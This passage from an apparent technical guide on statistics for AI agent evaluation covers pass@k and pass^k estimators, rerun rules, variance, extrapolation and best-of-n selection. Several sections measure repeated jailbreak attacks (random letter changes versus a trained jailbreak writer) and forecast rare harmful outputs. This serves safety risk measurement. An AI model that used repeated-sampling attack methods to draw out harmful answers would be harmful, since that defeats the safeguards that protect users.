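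Partial credit misleads even without the faulty formula. In a small trial on five real repair tasks, the agent passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but solved only one task. On one of the failed tasks, its program passed all 644 tests of features that already worked but failed both tests for the bug it was supposed to fix.

### Technical failures and reruns

If a fault stops a run before the agent has done anything, the run contains no information about the agent, and the evaluator can safely restart it. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, defines an error as this kind of fault, such as an isolated test environment that takes too long to start or an agent that won't install in it. The evaluators reran tasks that hit such errors and kept the latest result. If an agent started properly and then ran out of time, they counted the run as a failure.

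Faults in the middle of a run are harder to classify. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) reports that 4% to 7% of each model's runs ended abnormally under the initial harness, and 15% did on a second group of benchmarks. A failed call to the model may be bad luck, but a request that exceeds the model's input limit may result from the agent's habit of opening enormous files. After an improved harness removed nearly all these errors, some of the affected runs passed and others ended with a wrong answer or a timeout. An evaluator who leaves errored runs out of the score assumes that they would have passed as often as the rest, which is doubtful if long, difficult tasks cause most of the errors.

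Some evaluations test how an agent responds to a fault. When a payment request times out, the agent may not know whether the payment went through. Repeating the request could charge the customer twice, and giving up could leave the bill unpaid. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested such decisions, including whether models reuse the key that lets a service recognise a repeated request. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt labelled another key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". A harness that automatically retries every timeout would hide this weakness.

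Safeguards that interrupt a run aren't technical faults either. Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3 on a command-line benchmark, compared with 88.0 for Mythos 5. R&D World (2026) attributes the lower score to a safety classifier that sometimes hands the task to an older model partway through. The two models have the same weights, so the higher score is closer to what the model can do, while the lower one describes the product people use.

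For genuine faults, the evaluator should decide before testing which ones void a run, apply those criteria without looking at whether the run succeeded, and publish the number of excluded and rerun attempts for each model. Ignoring the result is the easiest step to get wrong, because people investigate failures more closely than successes. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance on each of 100 tasks and passes 50. Brief network faults occurred in 20 of the runs, ten that passed and ten that failed, but didn't affect the outcomes. An evaluator who looks for faults only among the failures gives the agent an uncounted second attempt at ten tasks. About five of those pass, and the reported score rises to about 55%. If the evaluator applies the same rule to all 100 runs, 20 tasks are rerun, about ten pass, and the score stays at about 50%.

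The rule should also limit the number of reruns and state what happens when they run out. In *CUA-SWE*, one web client could send a request up to ten times, while the mobile tests allowed only one try. A short network fault was therefore probably more likely to spoil a mobile run. All models in a comparison should at least have the same retry limits.

If a report states how many problems were excluded, readers can work out how much the exclusions could change the score. OpenAI left 23 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems out of its GPT-5 scores because their solutions did not reliably pass on its infrastructure. If a model solves 75% of the remaining 477, its score on all 500 would be between 71.6% (if it failed all 23) and 76.2% (if it solved them all), a range wide enough to reverse a close ranking.

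The evaluator also needs to record which run replaced which. Wang and colleagues list two "replacement slots" for Grok 4.6 on the mobile tasks, with one success between them, but can't tell which task the success belongs to. This doesn't affect the overall mobile score, but the model's success rate on one group of tasks could be anything from 0% to 100%.

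## Calculating scores from repeated runs

If an evaluator runs n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the task's pass@1 is c/n. The score for the whole test is the average of pass@1 over all tasks. The most obvious way to calculate pass@k and pass^k gives biased estimates.

### Estimating pass@k by counting

Suppose a model succeeds in one of ten recorded attempts at a task, and the claim is about its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Putting the observed 10% into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

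The standard method instead counts how many sets of five attempts include a success. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 126 of them contain only failures, drawn from the nine failed attempts. The other 126 include the one success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. With c successes there are n − c failures, so C(n − c, k) of the C(n, k) possible sets contain no success:

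estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If fewer than k attempts failed, every set of k attempts includes a success, so the estimate is 100%. The evaluator applies the formula to each task and averages the results.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the estimator to test Codex, an early OpenAI model that writes programs. Earlier researchers had generated exactly k programs per problem and reported the share of problems solved, but a score calculated that way can vary a lot from one evaluation to the next. Chen and colleagues recorded 200 attempts at each of 164 problems and estimated pass@k for values of k up to 100. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100.

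With numbers that large, C(n, k) can have dozens of digits, and a computer may round it badly. The fraction in the formula equals the product of the terms 1 − k/i for every i from n − c + 1 to n, which is much easier to compute. With a single success, the product has only one term, so the estimate is k/n.

### Why the simple formula is too low

If the model's true success rate is 10%, its true pass@5 is 41%. The evaluator doesn't know the true rate and has to estimate pass@5 from the ten attempts. Averaged over all possible outcomes of those attempts, the counting method gives 41%, while the simple formula gives only 35%. The simple formula does give 41% when exactly one attempt succeeds, but that happens only about 39% of the time. No attempts succeed about 35% of the time, and two or more succeed in the remaining cases.

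The formula underestimates pass@k on average because pass@k rises steeply when p is small and then levels off. An evaluator who sees no successes instead of one reports 0%, which is 41 points too low. An evaluator who sees two successes reports 67%, which is only 26 points too high.

The counting method avoids this because any five of the recorded attempts, chosen without looking at the results, are five separate attempts. The probability that all five fail is (1 − p)^5, and averaging over many such sets doesn't change the expected value. The simple formula in effect draws the five attempts with replacement, so the same failure can count more than once.

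For pass^k, the evaluator counts the sets that contain only successes:

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For pass^k, the simple formula, which raises the observed success rate to the power k, is too high on average. With nine successes in ten attempts, it gives a pass^5 of 0.9^5 = 59%, while counting the share of five-attempt subsets with no failures gives 50%. In a safety evaluation, the bias makes results look too reassuring in both cases, because it understates how often a persistent attacker would succeed and overstates how dependable an agent is.

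In the earlier example of ten tasks with ten attempts each, pass@1 was 52%. The same records give a pass@5 of 69.9% and a pass^5 of 40.1%.

The estimators assume that the attempts are independent and that the evaluator fixed n in advance. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on each attempt, and the harness allows two attempts but stops after a success. The model succeeds on the first attempt half the time (c/n = 1), on the second a quarter of the time (c/n = 1/2), and on neither a quarter of the time (c/n = 0). The average of c/n is therefore 62.5%, although the true pass@1 is 50%. The estimators also work only for k up to n. Forecasting a score for more attempts than the evaluator recorded requires further assumptions.

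The best sampling temperature can also depend on the number of attempts. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100, because a higher temperature produces more varied programs, which are more likely to include a correct one. An evaluator who calculates both scores from runs at one temperature may therefore understate one of them.

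### Variation between attempts

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any one evaluation. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how far off such estimates can be for software-repair agents. They tested three open-weight models, each in two harnesses and at two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on the same 500 tasks.

The spread of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical passes is easy to mistake for progress. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% in one harness with identical settings. A developer who ran it once before a change and once after could report a five-point gain even if the change had no effect. The standard deviation, which measures how far a single score typically falls from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

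The attempt budget made a much larger difference. In Bjarnason and colleagues' results, the largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5 was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in one harness. Their introduction describes this figure as the maximum gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but the gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is larger, at 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview.

They recommend estimating pass@1 from several runs per task, using a statistical calculation to choose the number of runs, and reporting pass@k and pass^k for some k above 1. They acknowledge that this is expensive, particularly for academic groups. The advice is sound for small differences between agents, but a single run of each is usually enough to detect a ten-point gap on a test of this size.

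### Variation between tasks

Extra runs make the score on those 500 tasks more precise, but they reveal nothing about tasks that aren't in the test. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty. For pass@1,

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / n) / number of tasks

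The between-task variance is how much the model's true success rate varies across tasks. The within-task variance is the noise in a single attempt, p(1 − p), where p is the model's true success rate on that task. The square root of the score's variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true value. Running more attempts per task reduces only the within-task contribution to the score's variance, while adding tasks reduces both contributions.

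Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with success rates drawn at random between 0% and 100%, and made 20 attempts at each. The average score was 48.3%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks, an easy mistake, gives a standard error of 2.5 points. Adding more attempts per task makes this understatement worse, because the incorrect standard error keeps shrinking even though there are still only 20 tasks.

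The standard error depends on whether the 48% solve rate describes only these 20 tasks or tasks of this kind in general. It is 2.0 points for the 20 tasks, where only attempt noise matters, and 7.3 points for the general claim.

The larger figure assumes that the tasks are independent random draws from the kind of work the claim covers. Few benchmarks meet that condition, because benchmark designers usually choose tasks that are interesting, difficult or easy to check. The framework also assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, and its formulas for pass@k and pass^k apply only to pass-or-fail results.

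Comparing two models on the same tasks removes much of the uncertainty about the difference between them, because a hard task lowers both scores. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model with a version that had received further training. On 98 retail tasks, the original scored 64.0% and the new version 67.9%, each with a standard error of about four points, but the 3.9-point difference had a standard error of only 0.8 points. Across all the business tasks, the new version's advantage was clear at pass@1, but at pass@5 and pass@20 they could not distinguish it from zero.

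### When k is close to n

Estimating pass@5 from only five attempts per task gives a very noisy result. Each task's estimate can only be 0% or 100%, and a single lucky attempt decides which. With 50 attempts per task, going from no successes to one raises the estimate by only 10 percentage points.

Recording more attempts makes pass@k estimates more precise. Under Milletarì and Kundu's exact variance formula for a single task, if the true success rate is 10%, the standard error of pass@5 is 49 percentage points with five recorded attempts, 33 with ten and 14 with fifty. Averaging over 100 similar tasks divides each of these errors by ten. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, observe that k is often close to n, the number of recorded attempts, because attempts cost money.

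In *APEX-Accounting*, for example, the two are equal. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, gave nine models 160 bookkeeping tasks, such as reconciling accounts and recording invoices, and ran each model eight times on every task. An attempt passes only if the answer meets every criterion that accounting experts set for the task, about 14 on average. These are the results for five of the models, with 95% intervals in brackets:

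| Model | pass@8 | pass@1 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 20.1% (13.9–26.6) | 9.5% (6.0–13.4) | 1.9% (0.0–4.4) |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 21.5% (15.3–28.1) | 7.7% (4.9–11.0) | 1.9% (0.0–4.4) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.9% (12.2–24.2) | 8.4% (5.2–12.1) | 2.6% (0.6–5.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.7% (8.6–19.5) | 4.1% (2.1–6.6) | 0.7% (0.0–2.0) |
| GLM-5.2 | 14.5% (9.4–20.1) | 4.0% (2.3–5.9) | 0.0% (0.0–0.0) |

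The best models solved only about a fifth of the tasks at least once in eight tries, and almost none in all eight. A different model leads each column, but the evidence for these rankings is weak. The highest pass^8, 2.6%, represents about four tasks. On pass@8, Muse Spark 1.1 solved 18 tasks that Claude Fable 5 never solved, and Claude Fable 5 solved 16 that Muse Spark 1.1 never solved, so the difference between them could easily be luck.

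Benchek and colleagues calculated the intervals with a bootstrap over tasks. They drew 160 tasks at random from the 160 in the test, allowing repeats, and calculated the score for that new set. They did this 10,000 times and reported the range that held the middle 95% of the scores. This simple method works for any of the three measures. Each drawn task keeps its recorded results, lucky or unlucky, so the interval reflects both variation between attempts and variation between tasks.

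The bootstrap also assumes that the tasks are independent random draws, which is doubtful here. The tasks come in ten groups of 16, and each group shares the files of one invented company. A model that misreads a company's accounts may fail several tasks in that group, which would make the intervals too narrow. The benchmark's creators also kept the groups on which three earlier models had scored lowest, so the scores don't reflect performance on average accounting work.

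Bootstrap intervals are also unreliable for scores at the extremes. GLM-5.2 has a pass^8 of zero with an interval from zero to zero, because resampling tasks that all scored zero can only produce zeros. This doesn't prove that the model could never complete a task eight times in a row.

Recording a few spare attempts also helps make up for runs that have to be discarded. Benchek and colleagues excluded runs that failed for outside reasons, such as an error at the model's provider, and this left some tasks with fewer than the eight results the estimator needs to calculate pass@8.

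### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian method starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each possible success rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. Hariri and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After c successes in n attempts, the estimated success rate is (c + 1)/(n + 2). One success in ten attempts gives an estimate of 2/12, or 16.7%. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true rate with 95% probability, is 2.3% to 41.3%. Averaging over the tasks gives a score and an interval for the whole test without resampling.

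If every task has the same number of attempts, this estimate always ranks models in the same order as plain pass@1, so its advantage is in the intervals. The intervals account for variation between attempts on a fixed set of questions. They don't show how the model would do on new questions, and they assume that attempts are independent.

The uniform prior can mislead on very hard tests because it starts by treating success rates of 2% and 90% as equally plausible. If the true success rate is 2% on every task and the evaluator makes ten attempts at each, the Bayesian estimate averages 10%. The paper also gives a way to attach the uncertainty to the plain average, which avoids this upward shift.

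Hariri and colleagues go further and recommend replacing pass@k altogether. They ran 11 models 80 times on four sets of mathematics competition problems and counted how many runs each measure needed for its ranking to settle into the final order. On one set, the Bayesian ranking needed 44 runs on average and the best version of pass@k about 70; on another, they needed 27 and 49. But the final order was the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 runs, which is pass@1. Pass@k measures something else, so there is no reason to expect its ranking to settle quickly into that order. The results are a good argument against using pass@k to rank models on single-attempt accuracy, but not against using it when an attacker can retry.

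Their simulations also show that ranking models with similar averages takes many attempts. With 30 questions, it took about 199 attempts per question to reach 95% confidence in the order of two models with true averages of 60.8% and 62.1%.

They advise against declaring a winner when two credible intervals overlap. The rule is easy to apply but stricter than it needs to be. Scores of 50% and 53%, each with a margin of 2 points, have overlapping intervals. But if the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is 2.8 points, so the 3-point gap is just large enough to declare a winner.

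### Choosing the number of attempts

An evaluator comparing two models or agents can choose n as follows:

1. Decide on the smallest difference in score, Δ, that would change a decision.
2. Run a small pilot and estimate σ, the standard deviation of the score from one pass through the test. A pilot of three or four passes gives a poor estimate if the evaluator only compares their total scores. It is better to estimate p(1 − p) for each task, average over the tasks, divide by the number of tasks and take the square root. Since c/n varies too, multiply each task's (c/n)(1 − c/n) by n/(n − 1) first.
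3. Calculate n = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)² and round up. This is the number of passes for each model. The 15.7 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.
4. If the claim concerns pass@k or pass^k, repeat the calculation with the standard deviation of that score, and make n several times larger than k if the money allows.
5. If the claim extends beyond the tasks in the test, check whether there are enough of them. Divide the standard deviation of the two models' task-by-task differences in true success rate by the square root of the number of tasks. No number of attempts can bring the standard error below this value.
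6. Fix n before the main test, and don't stop early because one model is ahead.

Bjarnason and colleagues use the formula in step 3. It assumes that both models have the same σ and that scores from repeated passes roughly follow a bell curve, which was consistent with 11 of their 12 configurations.

Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a 2-point difference between two agents on a test of 500 tasks, and σ is 1.5 points. Then n = 15.7 × (1.5/2)² = 8.8, so each agent needs nine passes, or 9,000 attempts in total. Detecting a 1-point difference would take 36 passes per agent, or 36,000 attempts in total.

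With 100 tasks of the same mix, σ would be about 3.4 points, and detecting the 2-point difference would take 45 passes per agent, again 9,000 attempts in total. The larger test is still better evidence about other tasks. If the gap between the agents' true success rates varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, more passes cannot reduce the standard error below 0.9 points with 500 tasks or 2 points with 100. A 2-point lead on the smaller test would then be no larger than the standard error.

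## How scores grow as attempts are added

A model's pass@1 doesn't determine its pass@k. For example, a model might have an average success rate of 1% on a test of 100 tasks. If every task has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, the model will solve about 63% of them at least once in 100 attempts. But if it always solves one task and never solves the others, its pass@k stays at 1% however many attempts it gets.

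### Unequal difficulty

The earlier formula for pass@k uses a single success chance, p, so it has to be applied to each task separately:

pass@k = average over all tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a given pass@1, the mixture formula gives the highest pass@k when all tasks are equally hard. Any spread in difficulty lowers pass@k, because extra attempts add nothing on tasks the model always solves and very little on tasks it almost never solves. But spread raises pass^k, which is the average of p^k, where p is the model's chance of solving a task in one attempt. For example, with a pass@1 of 1%, pass^100 is 1% if the model always solves one task in 100 and never solves the others, and practically zero if it has a 1% chance on every task.

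The effect is large in practice. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 answers per task from models of the time. (The title alludes to the monkeys who would eventually type out Shakespeare by chance.) Here are three of their results next to the score that the mixture formula would give if all tasks were equally hard:

| Model and test | pass@1 | Attempts (k) | pass@k if all tasks were equally hard | Measured pass@k |
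|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, competitive programming | 0.02% | 10,000 | 86% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics | 0.27% | 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, software repair | 15.9% | 250 | Nearly 100% | 56% |

Repeated attempts helped all three models a great deal, but far less than their average success rates would suggest.

### A worked beta-binomial fit

To estimate pass@k for more attempts than were recorded, an evaluator must model how difficulty varies across tasks. A common choice is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). When α is small, many tasks have a success chance close to zero. The number of successes in n attempts then follows a beta-binomial distribution, which combines the spread in difficulty with the luck of individual attempts.

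Under this model, the chance that all k attempts at a randomly chosen task fail is a product of k fractions:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

Each fraction is the chance that the next attempt fails if all the earlier ones did. The fractions rise towards 1 because a long run of failures suggests that the task is hard.

Suppose an evaluator's records give a pass@1 of 10% and a pass^2 of 2.8%. With equally hard tasks, pass^2 would be 10% squared, or 1%, so the excess shows how much the tasks differ. Matching the beta distribution to both scores gives

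α + β = (pass@1 − pass^2) / (pass^2 − pass@1²) = (0.1 − 0.028) / (0.028 − 0.01) = 4

The mean has to be 10%, so α = 0.4 and β = 3.6. The first fractions in the product are 0.90, 0.92 and 0.93, and the forecasts are as follows:

| Attempts (k) | pass@k, equally hard tasks | pass@k, fitted beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 75% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 90% |

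Matching two scores is easy to do by hand, but researchers usually compute the α and β that make the recorded success counts most probable. This method uses more of the data and works even when the number of attempts differs between tasks.

### Power laws

On a single task, the chance of having no success falls exponentially, because every attempt multiplies it by the same factor. If p is 10%, that chance is 35% after ten attempts, 12% after twenty and 0.003% after a hundred. Under the fitted distribution, the share of unsolved tasks falls much more slowly, from 25% after 100 attempts to 10% after 1,000, and each further tenfold increase in attempts divides it by about 2.5. This relationship, in which multiplying the number of attempts by a given factor always divides the unsolved share by a fixed factor, is called a power law.

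Brown and colleagues found that a curve based on a power law described most of their results well, with some exceptions, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal mathematics problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how a power law can arise even though the chance of failing each task falls exponentially with the number of attempts. After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the tasks whose success chance per attempt is well above 1/k, so most of the unsolved tasks have a chance below roughly 1/k. If the share of tasks with a chance below some small value x is proportional to x^α, as it is for a beta distribution, the unsolved share after k attempts is roughly proportional to k^−α. The overall score grows more slowly because harder tasks always remain.

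The researchers checked this on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. The success rate on each problem or prompt improved exponentially with more attempts, while the average success rates mostly followed power laws. Among the models under attack, Llama 3 8B was the exception. The attacks on it succeeded for every prompt within the attempts allowed, so there was no tail of very resistant prompts, and its average success rate rose faster than a power law.

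Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers may help create the pattern by choosing tasks with a wide spread of difficulty. If so, the exponent depends partly on the tasks chosen, and an evaluator can't assume it will be the same for a different set.

### Rankings that cross

Because scores grow at different speeds, rankings can reverse, as with models A and B earlier. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of attacking GPT-4.1-mini. One randomly changes letters and capitals in a harmful request, and the other uses a model trained to write jailbreaks. The trained attacker did better on a single attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had worked at least once on 93% of the harmful requests and the trained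 attacker on 75%.

The best-known case of one model overtaking another as attempts are added comes from research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training method, a model produces answers, a program checks them, and the training makes correct ones more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher with one attempt (k = 1), but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. The researchers concluded that the training makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and narrows the range of problems they can solve.

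Yang (2026) points out in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that error bars at each value of k can't establish that two pass@k curves cross, because every point on a curve reuses the same recorded attempts. Yang's test requires firm evidence that the trained model is ahead at some smaller k and behind at some larger one. On 1,000 mathematics problems, only one of nine publicly available trained models passed, narrowly, and none did after a correction for the number of models tested. But the tests often had little chance of detecting a small crossing (about 14% for one of the models), so these results don't show that the curves never cross.

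The limit on answer length also affected the comparison. One trained model never fell behind its base model with a limit of 8,000 tokens, seemed to fall behind at 16,000, and clearly did at 32,000. The 8,000-token limit cut off 31% of the base model's answers but only 12% of the trained model's, which hid the base model's advantage at large k.

With the 32,000-token limit and 1,060 new competition problems, Yang found clear crossings for two small models and none for two larger ones. The small models gained 7.6 and 11.4 points at k = 1 and lost about 2 points at k = 128. The losses came from 33 problems per model that the base model solved at least once and the trained model never solved. More than half of the trained models' answers to these problems were the same wrong answer repeated. For example, the base model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts, but after training it solved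 one 105 times and the other not at all.

These losses are much smaller than the 9 points in Yue and colleagues' example. Crossings depend on the model, the training and the test conditions, so reinforcement learning doesn't always produce them.

### Ability or lucky guessing

When a problem has few possible answers, a model given enough attempts can solve it by guessing. This weakens the case for treating any problem solved within k attempts as one the model has the potential to solve, as Yue and colleagues do. *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* (2025) describes a probability task with only 30 possible answers, on which a base model reached 100% after 8,192 attempts. Random guessing among 30 equally likely answers would reach 97% within 100 attempts. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results for this reason. Its trained model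 stayed ahead of the base model up to k = 128 on four mathematics tests, but the curves crossed at k = 4 on a test of general reasoning.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that base models often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and on this measure a trained model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024 attempts. The measure's weakness is its reliance on another model to judge the reasoning. Wen and colleagues confirmed the judge's reliability with manual checks, but even if its error rate is small, the chance of at least one error grows with k. If a judge wrongly accepts one faulty argument in 200, it will almost certainly accept at least one of 1,024 faulty arguments.

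Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading some of the solutions themselves. Among the hardest grade-school mathematics questions that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one correct chain of reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On a harder competition test, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They also found that the two models' scores crossed on programming tasks, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. So guessing probably doesn't explain the whole effect, although the hand-checked samples are small.

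Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), training does make some previously unsolved problems solvable, but pass@256 hides this because more problems stop being solved. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving familiar steps can bring new problems within reach. For example, a ten-step solution succeeds 0.1% of the time if each step has a 50% chance of success, and 35% of the time if each has a 90% chance. The model has learned no new kind of step, yet it can now solve a problem it would almost always have failed even with a hundred attempts. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved.

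Evaluators can still use large-k scores by reporting them alongside what random guessing would score at the same k. How much luck matters depends on whether the user or attacker can recognise a success.

### Forecasting risk from small samples

Running thousands of attempts on every harmful request is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict the results from fewer. Feng and colleagues' method, SABER, fits a beta distribution to n recorded attempts per request and then extends the measured attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests on which at least one attempt works. For a larger number of attempts N,

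predicted rate at N = 1 − (1 − measured rate at n) × (n/N)^α

In the worked example, the rate after 100 attempts was 75% and α was 0.4. The predicted rate after 1,000 attempts is therefore 1 − 0.25 × 0.1^0.4, or 90%.

The researchers tested the method on 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, two target models and two automated judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, and their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The simple formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, with each request's observed success rate as p, tends to give estimates that are too low and was off by 12.04 points on average.

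This is a big improvement, but the average makes the method look somewhat more reliable than it is. In half of the 12 combinations, the true rate was above 97%, which leaves little room for underestimating it badly. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a safety claim, and the worst was 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) found that the exponent changes as attempts are added, so a clean power law does not hold. It also found that SABER's beta model had more than twice the error of an alternative when both extrapolated from 100 attempts to 10,000.

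Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied what happens when the number of different requests grows. A developer might test a thousand requests before release and then receive millions, a few of which may be unusually good at drawing out harmful answers. The method works as follows:

1. Estimate each test request's probability p of producing the harmful output, even if it is far below 1%.
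2. Take the ten requests with the highest probabilities and convert each p to a score, −log(−log p).
3. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare such requests are. A request might be the worst in a hundred, for instance, or the worst in a thousand.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release, and convert the score back to a probability.

The researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is useful for spotting a risk that grows quickly, but the margin is wide. If the forecast chance of a harmful answer to the worst request is 0.1% per attempt and the true chance is between 0.01% and 1%, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts is between 1% and 63%.

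Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but does not cover other wordings. The method also depends heavily on ten data points and assumes that later requests resemble the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their approach after a failure.

### When to refuse to extrapolate

To test how far scores can be extrapolated, Yang trained five versions of one model, recorded 256 attempts per problem, and predicted how far each version would score above or below the base model at 4,096 attempts. The actual differences all fell within the forecast intervals, but the intervals were about 6 points wide and the differences were less than 1 point. For two of the five versions, the central forecast put the wrong model ahead.

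256 attempts are too few to distinguish between very small success rates. A problem that the model has a 0.1% chance of solving per attempt and one that it has a 0.001% chance of solving will both usually show no successes. In 4,096 attempts, the model has a 98% chance of solving the first at least once and a 4% chance of solving the second.

An evaluator should refuse to give a single extrapolated figure in any of these cases:

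- **No attempt succeeded on any task.** The best-fitting beta distribution then has a mean of zero and forecasts no risk at any k, however few attempts the evaluator made.
- **The result depends on tasks that may be impossible.** A beta distribution implies that the model will eventually solve everything. But Brown and colleagues found that Pythia models solved no competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each, and that a wrong answer key kept another model from reaching 100% on a mathematics test. In the worked example, the fitted curve predicts a pass@10,000 of 96%. If the tasks still unsolved after 100 attempts are impossible, it will stay at 75%.
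- **The conditions will change.** Records of independent attempts can't predict the success of an attacker who learns from failures, or of one whose account the developer closes after the tenth request.
- **Different reasonable curves lead to different decisions.** If a beta distribution puts a model below a safety threshold and another distribution that fits equally well puts it above, the evaluator needs more data.

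Evaluators can also test a forecast on their own records. If they have 200 attempts per task, they can fit the curve to the first 20 and check whether it predicts pass@200. An accurate prediction supports a tenfold extrapolation on similar tasks, but not a thousandfold one.

Adding attempts often takes less compute than it seems, because the evaluator doesn't have to repeat the easy tasks. To measure results at 4,096 attempts, Yang ran all 4,096 on only 700 of 3,000 problems, those that at least one model had solved in at most eight of 256 attempts. The models solved the rest so often that more attempts would have barely changed the score.

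## Selecting the best answer, run or model version

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, without testing whether the successful attempt can be identified. Most products must return one answer. With best-of-n selection, the probability that this answer is correct is the probability that at least one of the n candidates is correct, multiplied by the probability that the selector picks a correct one when there is one. Pass@k measures the first factor and in effect sets the second to 100%.

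That is realistic when the checker is almost never wrong, as with a program that verifies formal proofs. Elsewhere the second factor can be low. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), one small model eventually produced a correct answer to 98% of a set of mathematics problems, but a majority vote among its answers was right only about 43% of the time.

### What each kind of selector can deliver

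A majority vote submits the most common answer. It needs no checker, but it only works if answers can match exactly, which is common for numbers but rare for programs. As n grows, the vote settles on whatever answer the model gives most often. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, extra attempts make the vote less accurate while pass@k approaches 100%. If the wrong answers are scattered instead, 30% is enough for the right answer to win.

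A scoring model rates every candidate, and the harness submits the one with the highest rating. This can select a correct answer that is too rare to win a vote. But a larger n also brings in more wrong answers that the scoring model overrates, so the result depends on how well it judges the highest-rated candidates. In Iyengar's comparison, a score combined from many models picked a correct answer 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it did so about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single accept-or-reject verdict from a model acting as judge. The benefit also tends to level off early. Across 185 sets of scored answers, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, found that the median best-of-k curve was within about three points of its highest value by k = 10.

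A test suite accepts or rejects each candidate separately, and the harness can keep trying until one passes. If the suite rejects a correct answer, the harness can try again as long as it has attempts left, but it stops when a wrong answer passes, and that failure looks like a success.

### How false successes build up

If a checker wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers, a model that answers a task incorrectly 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of having at least one answer accepted. Its pass@100 would then be 63% on a test made up entirely of tasks it can't do.

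When the model can sometimes do the task, correct and incorrect answers compete to be accepted. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct and f the chance that the checker accepts an incorrect one, and assume that it accepts every correct one. An attempt is accepted with chance s = p + f(1 − p), and Iyengar's formula for n attempts reduces to

chance of submitting a correct answer = (p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

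The second part approaches 1 as n grows, but p/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct, doesn't change. It is a ceiling that no number of attempts can raise. With f at 1% and 100 attempts, the results are as follows:

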